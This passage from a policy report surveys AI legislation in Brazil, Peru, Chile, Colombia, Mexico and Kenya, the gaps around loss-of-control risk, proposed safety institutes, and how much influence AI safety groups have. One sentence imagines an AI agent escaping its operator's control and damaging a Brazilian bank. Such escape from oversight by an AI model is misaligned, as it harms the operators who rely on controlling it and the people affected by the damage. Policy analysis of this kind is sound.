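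The Chamber did advance other technology bills. On 3 December, deputies voted 311 to 160 for the main text of a bill on competition among the largest digital platforms, as Último Segundo's *Câmara aprova regras de concorrência para big techs* (2026) reports. In June, a Chamber committee approved a separate bill on the rights of AI consumers, described in TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). It would let people demand human review of automated decisions, which is the remedy needed in Orembo's example of a welfare system without appeals. Bills with one clear subject seem to move more easily through the Chamber than a framework for all of AI.

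PL 2338 is unlikely to take effect soon even if the Chamber passes it. Any amendment would send the bill back to the Senate, and most of its rules would take effect 730 days after publication. A law published on the last day of 2026 would therefore not apply in full until the end of 2028, and the systems it regulates will have changed a good deal by then.

### Peru, Kenya and the other bills

Peru passed Latin America's first AI law in July 2023. Levy Daniel (2025), in *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*, reports that civil-society groups criticized it for naming goals such as ethical and transparent AI without measures to achieve them. The criticism was fair when she wrote in February 2025, but later that year Peru implemented the law through a regulation containing the first binding general rules on AI to take effect in the region.

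| Country | Main instrument | Stage | Nearest approach to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | Law 31814 and its 2025 regulation | In force | Ban on autonomous weapons |
| Brazil | PL 2338 | Passed by the Senate, awaiting the Chamber | Ban on autonomous weapons, provisions on systemic risk, reports of serious incidents |
| Chile | Boletín 16821-19 | Bill in mid-2026 | None found |
| Colombia | PL 043/2025 | Bill in mid-2026 | None found |
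| Mexico | A "traffic light" bill that grades AI by risk | Bill in mid-2026 | None found |
| Kenya | National AI policy | In preparation | Not yet known |

All five Latin American instruments borrow from the EU's AI Act. Levy Daniel found most of the region's bills vague, and singled out Brazil's as the product of three years of discussion. A Costa Rican bill written by ChatGPT required developers to reduce bias and audit their algorithms but did not explain how. Argentina's government preferred very little regulation, hoping to attract investors.

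Kenya has a technical committee working on an AI policy, and Orembo is a member. The Communications Authority has set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies test new AI applications under the regulator's supervision. Orembo considers these encouraging first steps but thinks Kenya still lacks the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems. A sandbox can show whether a lending app treats customers fairly, but it is much less suited to testing whether the American model behind the app would help someone make a weapon.

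### Loss of control in the statute books

According to a Brazilian researcher's 2026 mapping of Latin American safety work, none of the region's main AI laws or bills has a provision on loss of control, a threshold based on computing power, or a functioning safety institute. This is true of Peru's law, the one in force, and appears to be true of the four bills in the table. Their drafters adopted the EU's rules on harmful uses but left out its extra duties for developers of the most capable models.

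Brazil's bill comes closest to an exception. It covers general-purpose models, mentions systemic risk, and requires reports of serious incidents. If an AI agent escaped its operator's control and damaged a Brazilian bank, the incident would presumably have to be reported, even though the rule was not written for such cases.

The claim is weaker if extended to every bill in Latin America. About 40 related proposals are attached to PL 2338 alone, and Levy Daniel found others in Argentina, Costa Rica and Uruguay. Any of them could contain an article on loss of control, though most will never become law.

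Ribeiro, the deputy drafting the region's most important AI bill, may also change its text. At a conference in Brasília on 11 November, he said that leaders of large AI companies were worried about rapid development and "o risco de perda de controle", the risk of losing control. Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026) also quotes him as saying that people must not delegate their responsibilities to machines. He wanted rules flexible enough for frequent updates. These remarks do not commit him to a particular article.

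#### A Brazilian institute

No government in Latin America runs a working AI safety institute. At the Paris summit in 2025, Brazil announced plans for one that would focus on environmental uses of AI, but it had not opened by mid-2026. The bill does not give such an institute a mandate or a budget, though it would have been an obvious place to do so.

Two organisations in Rio de Janeiro, the foreign-policy think tank CEBRI and the technology institute ITS-Rio, have proposed an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute. It would do technical work and advise the government, but would not regulate. The British and American institutes concentrate on new models from the leading developers, which they often test before release. Brazil mostly buys and adapts models from abroad, so the proposed institute would concentrate on how those models work in Brazil and how the country could benefit from them.

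This division of labour is sensible because Brazil would learn more from testing an imported model in Portuguese, on Brazilian public services, than from repeating British tests. An advisory body is also easier to create than a regulator, and it could more easily survive a change of government because it would threaten fewer interests.

The "opportunities" half of the name is a weakness because staff who must both promote AI and warn against it will feel pressure to soften the warnings. An African task force would face the same problem under a council whose partners want faster adoption. The institute would also need access to unreleased models, which foreign companies grant voluntarily, and it has no budget or legal mandate yet. Levy Daniel's alternative is a regional institute, which could spread the cost across several countries and bargain for access on their behalf. She also warns that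 new governments in the region often abandon their predecessors' agreements, and a regional institute would depend on several governments at once.

### Attendance and influence

The groups can document a good deal of attendance in 2026. ILINA and AI Safety South Africa got a presidential envoy to spend an evening with them, after he had attended what he said were about five global sessions that day. He told them their work was important. An hour of discussion rarely produces a policy, commitment or budget, and public records show none from the roundtable so far.

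The New Delhi promise on multilingual testing has a clearer history, but people outside AI safety field-building can claim most of the credit. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the promise to years of work by language-technology experts, civil-society advocates and academics. That description fits Masakhane, the African language network, much better than any group that teaches alignment courses.

CEGIA has worked on Brazil's PL 2338, but no article of the bill is known to come from CEGIA. Ribeiro attributed the worry about loss of control to the leaders of large AI companies, including some in the United States. Those leaders probably had more influence than any Brazilian organisation on his use of the phrase "loss of control" in his speech.

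Orembo is better placed than any of these groups because, as a member of Kenya's drafting committee, she can change the wording. But her organisation, Research ICT Africa, was working on technology policy long before AI safety field-building reached the continent. Okolo's influence within the UN also comes from her own career, and ILINA could hardly claim credit for it because she once wrote a brief with its coordinator.

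Influence at the UN is especially hard to trace. The co-chairs' emphasis on capacity matches what the Observatory requested, but the South Centre and many governments wanted much the same thing. Participants at a side event in Geneva, run by the Global Network Initiative and others, complained that international bodies do not show how outside contributions shape their decisions. The Observatory had asked the organisers to publish this information. Until they do, groups in Nairobi or Buenos Aires cannot prove that anyone used the papers they sent.

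Groups that work on national laws can make their influence easier to check. If CEGIA published the wording it wants before Ribeiro files his opinion, anyone could compare the two texts and see whether he adopted any of it.
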